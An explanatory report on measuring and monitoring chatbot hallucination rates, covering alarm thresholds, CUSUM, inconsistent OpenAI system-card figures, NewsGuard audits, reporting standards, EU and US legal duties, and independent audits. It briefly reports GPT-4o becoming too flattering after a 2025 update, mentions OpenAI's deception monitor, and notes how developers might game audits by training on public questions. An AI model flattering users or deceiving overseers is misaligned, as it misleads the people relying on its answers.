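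A developer needs an alarm threshold to decide whether a weekly error rate is unusually high. Suppose the developer checks 2,000 random replies a week and the long-run error rate is 2.8%. Sampling alone gives the weekly figure a standard deviation of √(0.028 × 0.972 / 2,000), or 0.37 percentage points. But the real rate also varies between ordinary weeks, sometimes more than between releases, as in OpenAI's data. If this adds a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the total is √(0.37² + 0.3²), or 0.48 points.

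An alarm set three standard deviations above the average goes off at 4.2%, or 85 errors in 2,000 replies. If the weeks are independent, a false alarm will occur about once in 14 years. A developer who ignored the ordinary variation would set the threshold at 3.9% and get a false alarm about every two years. Tracking many rates also increases false alarms. With 20 kinds of error, each with its own three-standard-deviation threshold, a false alarm would occur about every nine months.

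This alarm is slow to detect small, lasting increases. If the rate rose to 3.5%, the alarm would take 13 weeks on average to go off. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is faster because it adds up small excesses. Each week the developer subtracts a reference value (here 3.15%, halfway between the normal rate and the rate worth detecting) from the measured rate and adds the result to a running total that never goes below zero. Setting the alarm to go off when the total reaches 1.6 percentage points gives about as few false alarms as the weekly threshold.

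| Week | Measured rate | Running total, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 3.7% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 3.3% | 0.95 |
| 4 | 3.6% | 1.40 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 1.75 (alarm) |

No single week comes near 4.2%, but the total passes 1.6 in the fifth week, about the average delay for an increase of this size.

### The same model, two sets of figures

OpenAI's system cards show why comparisons need a fixed method. The first figures below for GPT-5 Thinking come from a chart in the GPT-5 card. The later ones come from the GPT-5.2 card, as Lyubimova reported them for AIgazine.

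| | GPT-5 Thinking, August 2025 card | GPT-5 Thinking, GPT-5.2 card | GPT-5.2 Thinking, GPT-5.2 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 4.5% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Responses with a major error | 4.8% | 7.3% | 5.8% |

Someone who compared GPT-5.2 with the August figures would conclude that false claims had fallen by 82% and responses with a major error had risen by 21%. Within the later card, false claims fell by 27% and responses with a major error by 21%.

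OpenAI notes in the GPT-5 card that comparison figures for live models come from their latest versions and may "vary slightly" from those at launch. The GPT-5.2 card has a similar note beside its tests for prohibited content. A fourfold difference is more than a slight variation, and a simple improvement in the model can't explain why one measure fell while the other rose.

In August, GPT-5 Thinking made about 7.5 claims per response, so a 4.5% error rate means about 0.34 false claims per response, most of them apparently minor. If the number of claims stayed the same, a rate of 1.1% means only 0.08 false claims per response, barely enough for 7.3% of responses to contain a major one. This suggests that either the later test counted few minor errors or its responses contained many more claims. The prompts or grader may also have changed. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing both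 methods' results for the same answers.

Other long-running series have similar problems. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sources, audits how often chatbots repeat false claims about controversial news. The average rate rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later, while the share of questions the chatbots declined fell from 31% to zero. Among the questions they attempted, the rate therefore rose from about 26% to 35%, so much of the overall increase came from chatbots answering questions they would once have declined.

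By January 2026 the rate was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). But that audit covered eleven chatbots, one more than before, and used only ten false claims. If the rate varies between claims with a standard deviation of 20 points, the choice of ten claims alone gives each audit a margin of error of about 12 points, so the fall from 35% could be due to chance.

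### What a published rate should state

Someone reading a hallucination rate needs enough detail to tell what it covers and whether they can compare it with another. A credible figure should come with:

- the exact model version, effort setting, tools and system prompt, and the dates of the replies
- the source of the questions or conversations, the method of selection, any weights, and what the sample left out
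- the unit and denominator, and the treatment of abstentions, minor errors and claims that nobody could verify
- the grader's version, and its sensitivity and specificity on this model's answers
- the sample size and a confidence interval that allows for the grader's mistakes
- the previous model's rate on the same questions, with the same grader

For the service in the earlier examples, two sentences can cover most of this, and a technical note can give the rest: "From November 2 to 15, 2026, 2.1% of conversations in the app contained a false claim (95% interval 0.7% to 3.6%). We checked 2,000 conversations, half of them requests for references, which we weighted to their 5% share of traffic."

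OpenAI gives some of these details in its announcement of GPT-5.2. It reports 30% fewer responses with errors than GPT-5.1 on ChatGPT queries, at maximum reasoning effort and with search, and warns that the models used as graders may make mistakes. It doesn't give an interval for this figure, and the figure may not apply to the many people who use lower effort settings. For its deception monitor, OpenAI reported a sensitivity of 84% and a precision of 81% (the share of flags that were right). Precision depends on how common deception is, and OpenAI measured precision on an internal set of conversations rather than on ordinary traffic, so specificity would have been more useful.

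### Acting on the result

The response to an increase in hallucinations depends on its cause. If a new version caused the increase, the developer can return to the old one, as OpenAI did in 2025 when an update made GPT-4o too flattering. OpenAI also changed the system prompt of the version that stayed in use. The GPT-5 system card doesn't describe a similar rollback for factual errors, but the method would be the same. A rollback won't help if the increase comes from a broken search tool or harder questions.

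When the problem is an outdated fact, the developer can supply a current document. The evaluator should then recheck the whole answer, not just the corrected claim. In the Full Fact trial, Grok's first answer attributed an invented remark about Britain to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani. After the fact check appeared, Grok's answer no longer included the remark but contained the false claim that Mamdani was not mayor.

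Some errors justify limiting how a model is used. For example, a chatbot that gets drug doses wrong could link to an official page instead of answering questions about them. A warning is easier to add, but a general one such as "check important information" doesn't help users identify the wrong answers. A specific warning such as "This rule differs in Scotland" is more useful because users then know what to check.

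Notifying the people who received false information is harder than estimating how many there were. Three wrong doses in a random sample of 2,000 conversations imply about 1,500 in a million, but the developer can identify only the three in the sample. To find the rest, the developer would have to search the full log for questions about the same drugs, and notifying users would require a protected way to link conversations to accounts. For a harmful error, adding a correction to the user's chat history may be worth that effort.

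The developer also needs to test whether a remedy worked. The rate that sets off an alarm is unusually high partly by chance, so the next week's rate will tend to be lower even if the remedy does nothing. An A/B test, which compares users who randomly receive the remedy with users who don't, avoids mistaking this drop for an effect of the remedy. If the error could cause serious injury, it is better to protect everyone first and test the remedy on stored questions.

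### Legal duties and liability

The laws in force by December 2026 mostly concern particular uses and serious harm, not ordinary wrong answers. The EU AI Act places its main monitoring duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. These include systems for hiring, grading exams and deciding who qualifies for public benefits, as well as safety components of certain regulated products. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyze data on a system's performance throughout its life, and Article 15 requires them to state its accuracy in the instructions. Most high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, so a provider needs to check which date applies to its system.

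Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, usually within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days if someone has died. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly causes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A false drug dose that killed a patient could qualify, but a wrong birthday normally would not. Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. None of these articles requires the developer of an ordinary chatbot to publish a hallucination rate. Incident reports, like lists of court cases, also omit errors that nobody noticed.

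In its 2024 guidance on generative AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists "confabulation" among the risks and recommends monitoring after release, but the guidance is voluntary. EU data protection law requires personal data to be accurate. The Austrian privacy group noyb cited this requirement in a 2024 complaint that ChatGPT had given a wrong birthday for a public figure.

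Courts have reached different results in different kinds of cases. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable after its website chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after traveling. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled against a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The court relied partly on OpenAI's warnings about errors and on the fact that the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. Later that year, a Hamburg court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI over a false statement by Grok about the funding of the campaign group Campact.

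These rulings don't establish a general rule. Air Canada was held responsible for information it gave its own customer, while the other two cases were about harm to reputation under different countries' laws. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, may help people who suffer injury or property damage. But its preamble excludes mere information from the definition of a product, so it's unclear how courts will treat a chatbot's false answer.

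### Independent auditors

Developers choose which tests to run and which results to publish, and the two GPT-5 figures show how much a result can depend on an unexplained choice of method. Full Fact argues that the public needs more than companies' own assurances. It cites the head of Microsoft AI, who told the BBC there was broad agreement on independent audits with access to companies' systems. Elena Simperl of the ODI links safe use of chatbots in public services to investment in independent benchmarks.

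Auditing 2,000 replies by hand would take a person about 1,250 hours, assuming 7.5 claims per reply (about 15,000 in total) and five minutes to check each claim. A model can do most of the checking, but people still have to measure the checker's mistakes for each new model. This workload is a reason to audit widely used services first, and to audit them thoroughly every few months instead of superficially every day.

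Privacy is a stronger objection to giving auditors access to logs. An auditor could work inside the developer's secure environment, read only conversations from users who had agreed to human review, and take away only totals. The auditor would then see fewer conversations than the developer can use, and users who agree to review may ask different questions from those who don't. But the auditor could still confirm that the developer drew the sample and calculated the rate as described.

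Developers could also game an audit by training on its questions, especially if the set is small and public. Full Fact publishes its 22 questions and benchmark answers in an appendix, which lets others check its judgments but also lets a developer correct those 22 answers and little else. A developer might also recognize the test if one account sends the same questions every day. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, Full Fact promises to publish results in full. An auditor can do that and still limit gaming by keeping some questions private until it retires them, replacing questions regularly, and sending them from ordinary consumer accounts.
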